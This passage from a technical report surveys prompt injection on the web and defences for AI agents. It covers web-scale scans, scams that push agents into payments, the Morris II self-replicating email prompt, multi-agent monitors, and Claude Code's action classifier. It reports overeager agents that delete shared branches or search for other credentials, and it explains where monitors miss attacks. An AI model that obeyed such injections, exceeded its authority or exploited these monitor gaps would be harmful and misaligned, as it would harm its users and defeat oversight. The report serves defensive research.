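overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 × recall of stage 3

As a hypothetical example, if the phrase search found half of all injections and the other stages each kept 95% of those that reached them, the whole process would find 45%. Google acknowledges that its search might miss uncommon wording.

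#### What the scan found

Google sorted the injections into six groups:

- Pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance that asks AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries.
- Promotion of a business over its competitors.
- Attempts to keep AI systems away. One tried to waste their resources with a page that never finishes loading.
- Attempts to steal data, of which there were few.
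- Attempts to make an assistant delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

Most of the hidden instructions came from individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025. The method may partly explain this, since searching for well-known phrases will mostly find people who copied them.

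Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be a dozen pages or thousands. If the total is small, a single site that adds the same text to all its pages could change it substantially.

Common Crawl leaves out most social media, pages that require a login and sites that ask crawlers to stay away. According to AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), 17.8% of the 6,368 leading sites whose crawler rules it could read block Common Crawl's crawler. Site owners who object to AI systems are probably more likely than others to block it, so both scans may undercount the messages telling AI systems to keep out.

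### A count across 1.2 billion URLs

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases, which they produced by collecting phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations and swapping in alternative words. They chose this method over machine-learning detectors, which they judged would need too much computing power at this scale. Their algorithm looks for all the phrases in one pass, so its running time depends on the amount of text rather than the number of phrases.

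The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. Software then grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, so reviewers could judge identical copies together. Two reviewers studied a sample of 1,000 groups to learn the common kinds of false alarm, such as tutorials and code examples. They opened representative pages in a browser and checked the remaining unclear cases one by one. A match counted as an injection if it worked as an instruction to an AI system, but not if the page quoted or explained it.

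The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across just 285 hosts. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected servers, brought the totals to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

trackr.live points out that the three sources shouldn't be combined to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages containing the phrases. It also criticises the handling of response headers, which are lines of information that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. The reviewers accepted every match in a header as an injection, on the grounds that such phrases would hardly appear there by accident. That is plausible, but a test server or a copied configuration could also produce one.

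Headers account for 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in Common Crawl. In ordinary page content, the reviewers confirmed only about 30% of the matches. The rest were false alarms, which fits Google's experience.

#### Who writes them, and where

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Most of the rest were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. Across all three sources, 54 templates account for 95% of injections. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

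About 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. When the researchers loaded the pages containing the rest in January 2026, 34% of those remaining injections were gone, 59% were hidden by styling and only 5% were visible.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help detectors. Invisibility alone can't be enough, because every web page has headers and most have metadata, and these are natural places for a site owner to write to software. How instructions are delivered also varies between samples. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that plain visible text was the most common form of delivery, at 37.8%.

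The researchers also classified what the injections were for. An injection can appear in more than one row:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether the reader is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
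| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The paper calls the first group offensive, but the label is debatable. Some of the requests for nonsense appear in notices objecting to AI training, so whoever wrote them may have seen them as self-defence.

### The false alarms at this base rate

In Common Crawl alone, 9,676 affected pages among 1.2 billion URLs is about one in 124,000, or very roughly one in 100,000. This is far below the base rate of one in a thousand in the earlier example. For a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%:

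false alarms per affected page ≈ 0.001 × 124,000 ≈ 124

ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages in Liu's study. At that rate, it would raise about 620 false alarms for every page that contained an injection, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every injection.

The phrase search did much better on this measure. It wrongly matched about 10,700 pages, or 0.0009% of the total, which is about one false alarm per affected page. It had so few false alarms because it looked only for specific wording, and nobody knows what share of injections it missed. It is therefore a good first stage for searching an archive, but isn't enough on its own to protect an agent.

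The burden of false alarms looks smaller for a single agent. If an agent read 100 randomly chosen pages a day, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% would raise a false alarm about every ten days. The agent would come across an affected page about every three and a half years.

Agents don't choose pages at random, though. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should lower the risk for most browsing, but an attacker can raise a malicious page in the search results for a particular query. The count is also a lower bound, because the scan covered only known phrases in text. It would miss most injections in other languages, all those in images, and any that a site shows only to AI agents.

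The base rate also depends on what counts as an injection. Attempts to steal data or make an AI system run harmful commands appeared on at most 151 pages across all three sources. If a monitor were meant to catch only these attempts, the base rate in Common Crawl would be no more than about one page in eight million. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would then raise about 8,000 false alarms for each page that contained such an attempt.

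### Whether models obey them

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each answer by hand.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Model produced no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
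| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

On plain text, small models (up to 8 billion parameters) obeyed in 8% of runs, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups of models.

The researchers think plain text is riskier because it lacks the HTML markup showing that a sentence came from a comment or an invisible element, so a hidden sentence looks like any other on the page. Some models couldn't handle the longer forms, which lowers the figures for those forms, but this explains little of the difference. Counting only the runs that gave a usable answer raises the figure for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

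The figure for plain text may be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally drops its headers and comments, so any injections there would never have reached the model.

Detectors that screen only the extracted text lose the same information. They can't distinguish sentences a person could see on the page from hidden ones, so an operator may do better to screen the page before extraction.

The two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway.

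These rates come from summarisation tasks in which the models had no tools, and many of the injections were jokes. They don't show how an agent would respond to a carefully written attack that fits its task.

### Scams aimed at agents

Other reports from 2026 describe more serious attempts, though they come from security companies with products to sell. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working. The security firm Forcepoint, whose report came out in the same week as Google's, found injections with complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect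 Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to target AI agents.

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two live campaigns and tested both on 26 models. The first used a fake documentation page for a piece of software. The attackers had manipulated search results so that an agent looking for help with that software would be likely to find the page. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error. In a sandbox with no real money, four of the 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini.

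Zscaler had given its test agent a payment tool with no spending limit, so the result shows what can happen without containment. Requiring confirmation for each payment would have given the user a chance to stop it. The page also asked human visitors to pay. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so these payments are not evidence that a real agent fell for the scam.

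The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell AI systems that the fake site was the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it had other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other sources. When Zscaler included the real site, none of the 26 models was fooled. This supports the argument that false claims are most dangerous when an agent can't check them. A detector could make the same comparison by looking up the official address before judging the text.

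### What site owners may ask of an AI

Much of what the two scans found is neither a scam nor an attack in the ordinary sense. Site owners have long given instructions to software through files such as robots.txt, which lists pages for crawlers to avoid. A newer file, llms.txt, provides language models with a short guide to the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 llms.txt files and found injections in only a few. The format grants no permissions and blocks nothing, but Southern (2026) reports in *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* that some owners use it for crawler rules.

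A monitor that flagged all text addressed to AI systems would flag a lot of harmless material. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI. Nearly all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Searching for AI-related header names would also have flagged 910 sites whose headers weren't meant for AI.

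Harmless notes can use the wording of an attack. *Which AI actually reads your site?* (Klubochkina and Turner, 2026), an article from the web design firm Evil Martians, opens with a note to AI agents about where to find a cleaner copy of the page. The note begins with almost the same words as one of the phrases in Google's first-stage search.

The definition of injection based on authority helps to sort these cases. Site owners may decide what their pages contain and can reasonably say how they want software to use them. They have no authority over the advice an agent gives its user, or over what it does elsewhere. On that basis, a monitor could treat common requests as follows:

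| What the owner asks an AI system to do | What changes for the user | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Read a cleaner copy of the page | Little, if the copy is accurate | Allow it, and screen the copy like any other page |
| Stay away from the site | The agent may lack a source | Don't raise an attack alarm, but tell the user |
| Add context to a summary | The owner influences the answer | Allow relevant context, attributed to the site |
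| Include a phrase that reveals the use of AI | Someone else learns that an AI was involved | Ask the user |
| Recommend a business or favour a job applicant | The advice becomes biased | Flag it |

Requests to add context are the hardest to judge by their wording. Google counts its example as harmless, but notes that the same kind of request would be malicious if it added misinformation or sent users to another company's site. A monitor would have to assess the added content as well as the request.

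Promotion is easier to classify. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, compares it to the hidden text that site owners once used to influence search engines. A spa that describes itself as the best in town is advertising, and an agent can report the claim as the spa's own. If the spa instead tells the agent to write only positive reviews, it is trying to decide what the user hears, and a monitor should flag the request whether it is visible or hidden.

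Messages that tell AI systems to stay away are harder to rate. Unit 42 rates harmless anti-scraping text as low severity, but it rates text that makes an assistant refuse to process a page as medium, the same rating it gives to biasing reviews and hiring decisions. Both kinds of message can leave the user without an answer, so the distinction makes more sense if it depends on the method. An agent can decline a request not to read a page, but deliberately triggering its safety filters takes away that choice.

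Phrases that reveal the use of AI create a conflict between the owner's interests and the user's. Some employers, for example, put them in job advertisements to identify automated applications. An employer may reasonably want to know whether an applicant used AI, but an agent that added the phrase without telling its user would reveal this without the user's permission.

The user can also give a site more authority. Andrews placed test instructions in a site's headers and had three Claude models visit it. By default they didn't act on the instructions, but in nine further runs the user asked them to do whatever the site directed, and they obeyed in seven. A monitor that checks only whether the user authorised the source would have let those instructions through, so it also needs to check whether the user would expect each resulting action.

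## Detecting prompts that copy themselves between assistants

A hidden instruction on a web page affects only the agents that visit the page, but one in an email can spread further because email assistants also write messages. If an assistant repeats the instruction in a message it sends, the recipient's assistant may read it and repeat it in turn. Researchers call text that spreads this way a self-replicating prompt. It resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

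A monitor can look for the copying as well as the instruction. If it can catch the assistant passing on a sentence from an email, it doesn't have to decide whether that sentence is a legitimate request. But people also pass on a lot of text for good reasons, so the monitor still has to tell malicious copying from ordinary forwarding.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated a self-replicating prompt called Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They tested it in a laboratory on an email assistant they had built.

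Like Copilot, the assistant retrieved relevant old emails whenever the user asked it to write something. A malicious email could therefore sit in a mailbox until the assistant retrieved it for a later, unrelated request.

The test used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees, half sent and half received. When the assistant gave the model 20 old emails as context, the whole attack worked in about one in five of the replies and expanded user drafts. In those cases, the assistant retrieved the malicious email, copied it and added private information from the mailbox. The information went to the message's recipients, not to the attacker, so Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as embarrassing the users.

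They also passed the prompt along chains of 20 simulated employees, assuming that each assistant retrieved it. Its success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th step, then fell to 40–80% by the 20th, depending on how many emails the model read. The models were from the generation of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

### Comparing what an assistant reads with what it writes

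Cohen and colleagues' detector is called Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It runs after the model has drafted a message:

1. It compares the draft with each email the model has just read, using three measures of similarity.
2. It keeps the highest score on each measure.
3. A small classifier combines the three scores into a probability that the draft contains a self-replicating prompt.
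4. If the probability is above the threshold, the user gets a warning and decides whether to send the message.

The three measures are standard ways to compare texts. BLEU counts short runs of words that match exactly. METEOR also counts partial matches. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. In the main version, the classifier is a logistic regression, which weights and adds the three scores, as a linear probe does with the numbers in a hidden state.

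To build the dataset, the researchers had Gemini reply to 50 emails received by each of 100 Enron employees, with ten old emails as context. They then repeated the process with a self-replicating prompt in one of the ten. This gave 10,000 examples, half of them harmless. They trained on 70% of the examples and tested on the rest.

On the test set, Virtual Donkey caught every attack with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.015, using a threshold adjusted to catch every attack with as few false alarms as possible. At the default threshold of 0.5, it also caught every attack, but the FPR was 0.028. METEOR alone did slightly better than all three measures together, with an FPR of 0.012 at its own adjusted threshold.

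All the attacks in this test used the same prompt as the training examples, so the perfect score shows that the detector recognises copies of one known prompt. Tests on other prompts and other people's mail are more informative.

### Quoted replies and forwarded messages

Suppose a colleague writes, "The budget meeting has moved to Tuesday at three in room four." A simplified version of ROUGE-L is the share of the words in the outgoing message that also appear, in the same order, in the incoming one:

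| Outgoing message | Total words | Words from the original | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, I will be there." | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| The same reply, with the original quoted below | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| "Please see below," with the original forwarded | 15 | 12 | 80% |

The last two messages are harmless, but most of their text is copied. A similarity measure can't distinguish a repeated meeting time from a repeated instruction to an assistant. Virtual Donkey examines only what the model wrote, so a quotation that the mail program adds afterwards shouldn't affect the score. The confusion arises when the assistant itself reproduces the text, for example because the user asked it to pass on meeting details.

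Cohen and colleagues point out that an FPR of 0.015 means about one false alarm in every 66 messages. In an office whose assistants write 10,000 messages a day, nearly all of them harmless, that comes to:

10,000 × 0.015 = 150 false alarms a day

At the default threshold, there would be 280 alarms. If 500 employees shared the 150 alarms equally, each would get one about every three days. That may be tolerable, because the user only needs to reread a draft after a mistaken warning. But if ten of the 10,000 messages contained a self-replicating prompt, only about one alarm in 16 would be genuine, and users might stop reading the warnings carefully.

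### Tests on unfamiliar data

The researchers tested the detector on attacks with three other aims, on 20 other jailbreaking prompts and on a different collection of mail, the published emails of Hillary Clinton. The last column shows the FPR if the threshold is reset for each test so that the detector misses nothing:

| Test data | Attacks caught, default threshold | FPR, default threshold | FPR when every attack is caught |
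|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New aim: a comic persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New aim: phishing | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New aim: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreaking prompts | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector performed well on new prompts in Enron mail. It did worse on the Clinton emails, even though the attack was in its training data. An FPR of 12.3% would mean 1,230 false alarms a day in the example office. The type of mail evidently mattered more than the wording of the attack, as Liu also found for text classifiers.

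The last column shows why a TPR of 1.0 can be a misleading target. In the test with new jailbreaking prompts, catching the final 1% of attacks would require flagging almost half of all harmless messages.

Fortunately, a detector can stop a worm without catching every copy. What matters is how many other assistants each infected one goes on to infect. If that number is R without a detector, and each copy has the same independent chance of being caught, then

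new infections per infected assistant = R × (1 − TPR)

The worm tends to die out if each infected assistant infects fewer than one other on average. According to Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's documentation for *Here Comes the AI Worm*, a later version of the research, which appeared at a 2025 security conference, estimates that each infected assistant would infect 20 others within one to three days. If each assistant were cleaned up after the time it would take to infect 20 others without a detector, and users never sent a flagged message, the detector would need a TPR above 95% to make the worm likely to die out. With the 98.8% from the test on new jailbreaking prompts, each infected assistant would infect 0.24 others. With the 93.6% from the Clinton emails, it would infect 1.28, and the worm would keep spreading, though far more slowly.

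The later version renames the detector DonkeyRail and reports a true positive rate of 1.0, a false positive rate of 0.017, and a delay of 7.6–38.3 milliseconds per message. The detector is fast because it doesn't need a second language model.

Cohen and colleagues did not test Virtual Donkey against adaptive attackers in the original paper, but they acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to them. They describe it as a way to make attacks harder to build. They also considered storing only mail from known senders, or only mail that the user had written or answered. Either restriction has much the same drawback as making Copilot ignore external emails.

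### Messages as links in a graph

Virtual Donkey checks one assistant at a time. When an organisation runs a team of agents, a monitor can also use the pattern of messages among them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, represent the team as a graph, in which each agent is a point and a link runs from one agent to another if the first sends messages to the second. After each round of conversation, their monitor takes four steps:

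1. A text-embedding model converts each agent's statements, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's list using the lists of the agents that write to it.
3. A final layer converts the updated list into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The monitor cuts the outgoing links of every flagged agent, so the others no longer receive its messages.

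In simplified form, with hᵢ for agent i's list and eⱼᵢ for the messages from agent j to agent i:

updated hᵢ = combine(hᵢ, summary of all pairs (hⱼ, eⱼᵢ))

probability that agent i is compromised = σ(score(updated hᵢ))

The second step lets the monitor judge an agent's statement alongside what other agents have told that agent. G-Safeguard learns to distinguish normal agents from compromised ones using labelled examples of both. The researchers produced these examples by running teams in which they had assigned some agents to act as attackers.

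Most of these attackers tried to persuade the other assistants of wrong answers to quiz questions. Some had false records in their memory or passed on attacks involving tools. None used self-replicating prompts like the one in Morris II, so the tests measure the broader problem of how bad information and bad behaviour spread.

#### Results by layout, model and size

Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly, so their figures include honest mistakes. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share was 29% in the initial round. After three rounds of discussion, it was 46% without the monitor and 27.5% with it. The benefit was greatest in well-connected teams. With DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star layout, where one agent connects to all the rest, the share rose from 25% to 74% without the monitor and to 29% with it.

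The G-Safeguard monitor didn't always help. In tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the monitor than without it in all four layouts. In the chain layout, for example, 29% of agents misbehaved with it and 21% without it.

Wang and colleagues also trained the monitor on teams of eight agents and applied it to larger teams without retraining:

| Agents in the team | Misbehaving after three rounds, no monitor | Misbehaving after three rounds, G-Safeguard |
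|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The main limitation they acknowledge is that the monitor identifies an attacker after some other agents have already been compromised, so it can only limit further spread.

### Learning only from normal behaviour

Labelled examples of attackers are hard to find outside experiments, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a monitor only on normal conversations. The monitor describes each agent with three lists of numbers, which represent the agent's own response, the average response of its neighbours and the average response of the whole team. A small network then compresses the three lists into one.

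With no real attacks to learn from, BlindGuard makes artificial ones by adding random noise to the numbers for some normal agents. Training pulls the normal agents' lists together and pushes the altered ones away. In use, an agent's anomaly score depends on how similar it is to the team:

anomaly score = −(average similarity to all agents in the team)

Suppose four of five agents have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. If each agent's similarity to itself counts as 1, the four score −0.80 each and the fifth scores −0.44. The fifth has the highest score, so it is the most suspicious.

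In Miao and colleagues' main tests, three agents were compromised, and BlindGuard always flagged the three with the highest scores. These tests measure how well it ranks agents, but not how often it would raise an alarm in a team with no attacker.

BlindGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across layouts and attacks, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 for G-Safeguard. Labelled attacks are evidently very useful when the monitor later faces the same kind. BlindGuard did better when both monitors had been set up using misleading-prompt attacks and then faced memory attacks, scoring 0.73 to 0.79 while G-Safeguard fell to between 0.60 and 0.64. Miao and colleagues caution that all their tests were simulations and that BlindGuard, like G-Safeguard, acts only after an attacker is inside the team.

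### Later monitors and independent tests

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces XG-Guard, a monitor that also learns without labelled attacks and narrows the gap between the two approaches. Its AUROC exceeded 0.90 in every setting, although G-Safeguard still did best overall.

Successors from 2026 address other weaknesses. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have converted. In its tests, G-Safeguard reduced the success rate of tool attacks on GPT-4o mini agents from 67.5% to 13.1%, but that of misleading prompts only from 59.3% to 31.7%. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates the team's communication so it can act before an attack spreads. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) points out that G-Safeguard is trained once and does not adapt as attacks change.

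In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the more basic criticism that most such defences assume that malicious messages are obvious from their meaning and that agents take turns in step. They argue that real attacks are becoming subtler and that real agents work at different speeds. Their monitor reads the models' internal activations instead. On subtle attacks, it reached an F1 of 0.94 when agents worked in step, 0.22 above the graph-based monitors.

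The agents' roles matter too. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) notes that G-Safeguard's original evaluation used agents that all had the same role, though Wang and colleagues also tested it on teams with mixed roles, where it identified attackers with over 80% accuracy. The 2026 study rebuilt G-Safeguard and BlindGuard for a recommendation system in which some agents represent users and others represent products. G-Safeguard reduced contamination of the user agents in every case, and BlindGuard reduced it moderately in most.

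Agents often behave abnormally even without an attacker. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles and checked every action automatically. In the data they used to test detectors, 19.7% of 17,180 actions were wrong. An agent that misread a clue often caused later agents to fail.

Ma and colleagues tested 25 anomaly detectors on these natural errors. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. Errors that started a chain of failures were among the hardest to detect. The tests involved no injections, but a monitor in a working team would have to deal with errors like these. If a fifth of normal actions are wrong, and wrong information spreads between agents without an attacker, neither an odd statement nor its spread is strong evidence of an attack.

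### Evidence of real spread

Nearly everything known about self-replicating prompts comes from controlled tests. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) treats Morris II as a demonstration that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence of one on public email. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the paper's full scenario, in which dormant instructions reach many agents and later trigger coordinated damage. This does not rule out that a prompt has spread between real assistants.

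Tests have come closer to real products since the first Morris II experiments. The documentation for the 2025 version lists a full demonstration on Google's Gemini for Workspace. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that self-replicating attacks can spread in tests of widely used agent software, although the software's built-in sandbox stopped them when it was switched on.

Agents can also pass on goals and beliefs through ordinary persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a cause to promote, such as whale conservation or the dominance of AI over people, and let the team work for 30 turns. To detect adoption, an LLM judge read the notes each agent had saved to its memory file. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly advocated the cause. The researchers had also tried judging the conversations and questioning the agents afterwards,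 but both gave noisy results.

Harmless causes spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, few causes reached the rest of the team. A brief warning in the agents' system prompts made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

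## Watching actions and logs in coding and office agents

Most of the damage an injection can do happens when the agent acts on it, whether the injection comes from a web page or from another assistant. A monitor can therefore check each action against what the user asked for, without analysing the injection's wording. Anthropic has published detailed results for such a monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. Anthropic has also described failures in Claude Code and in Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work.

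### From permission prompts to auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. This made the user the monitor, but Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the requests, rising to 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they looked closely.

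Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran its automated classifier on the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
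|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

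The testers had less to lose than developers protecting their own files, so the study may understate how well people do in real work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about subtler cases.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with two monitors. It began as a research preview in March 2026, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

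### How auto mode checks an action

Each time the agent proposes an action, auto mode works through these steps:

1. Fixed rules let some actions through. Reading and searching files can't change anything, and a developer can review edits inside the project folder through version control.
2. Everything else goes through the two stages of the action classifier, a language model with written instructions. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
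3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of a way around the block.
4. If the action goes ahead, an injection probe scans the result before the agent reads it. Its warning tells the agent to treat suspicious content with caution and return to the user's request.

Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, so if mistakes were independent, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be about one in 16 million. Mistakes aren't independent, because an agent may retry something similar, but a run of blocks is still good evidence that the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't or that the classifier has misinterpreted the task.

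The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, however the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. By default, it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. More than 20 rules cover actions to block, such as destroying or leaking data, disabling security logs, running code from unknown sources and skipping reviews. An organisation can edit the rules, add exceptions and list its own trusted services.

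Auto mode also suspends any existing user rules that let the agent run arbitrary code. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a permission prompt, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. If auto mode kept such rules, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

#### What the classifier needs to know

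Anthropic tried giving the classifier other inputs before settling on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions when it also received tool outputs and the agent's explanations. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. The user's request allowed the classifier to tell wanted actions from unwanted ones, much as the request helps a monitor that compares an instruction with the user's task.

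Delegation complicates this comparison. When the main agent gives part of a job to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action it specifies appears to be authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the second agent receives it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, in case an injection took control of it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but still passes them on.

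### Actions that go beyond the request

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds its authority. In one internal incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it deleted branches on the shared server. In another type of case, an agent that couldn't log in searched for other credentials. An injection can cause the same actions.

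Anthropic reports that about 83% of overeager actions were caught, but this figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated a general request as consent to a specific destructive step. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

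Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised this same problem about vague delegation. An action classifier doesn't need to determine whether a sentence in an email is an injection, but it does need to determine how far the user's permission extends, which the user may never have specified.

Giving the classifier more information about the setting can help it catch attacks. In a two-week project, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier extra facts, such as whether a repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore probably did not come only from learning particular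 attacks.

Weaker evidence from everyday use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, however, and some may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

### When the harmful request comes from the user

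In the February 2026 test where Claude completed the data theft in 24 of 25 runs, the employee had received what looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help. Anthropic concludes that a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect, and that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. The only reliable defence was to restrict which files the agent could open and where it could send data.

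Auto mode's classifier has since gained a category of actions it should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier no longer has to determine whether the user consented, but it still has to recognise the action as a leak. Anthropic hasn't published a repeat of the employee test with the new rule.

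### What the probes add

Anthropic gives no true-positive or false-positive rate for its injection probes, but its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, show how often attacks succeed with and without the probes.

The card that Anthropic published in September 2026 for Fable 5.1 includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for models that reason before they answer:

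| Attacker | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Original | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Original | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
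| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
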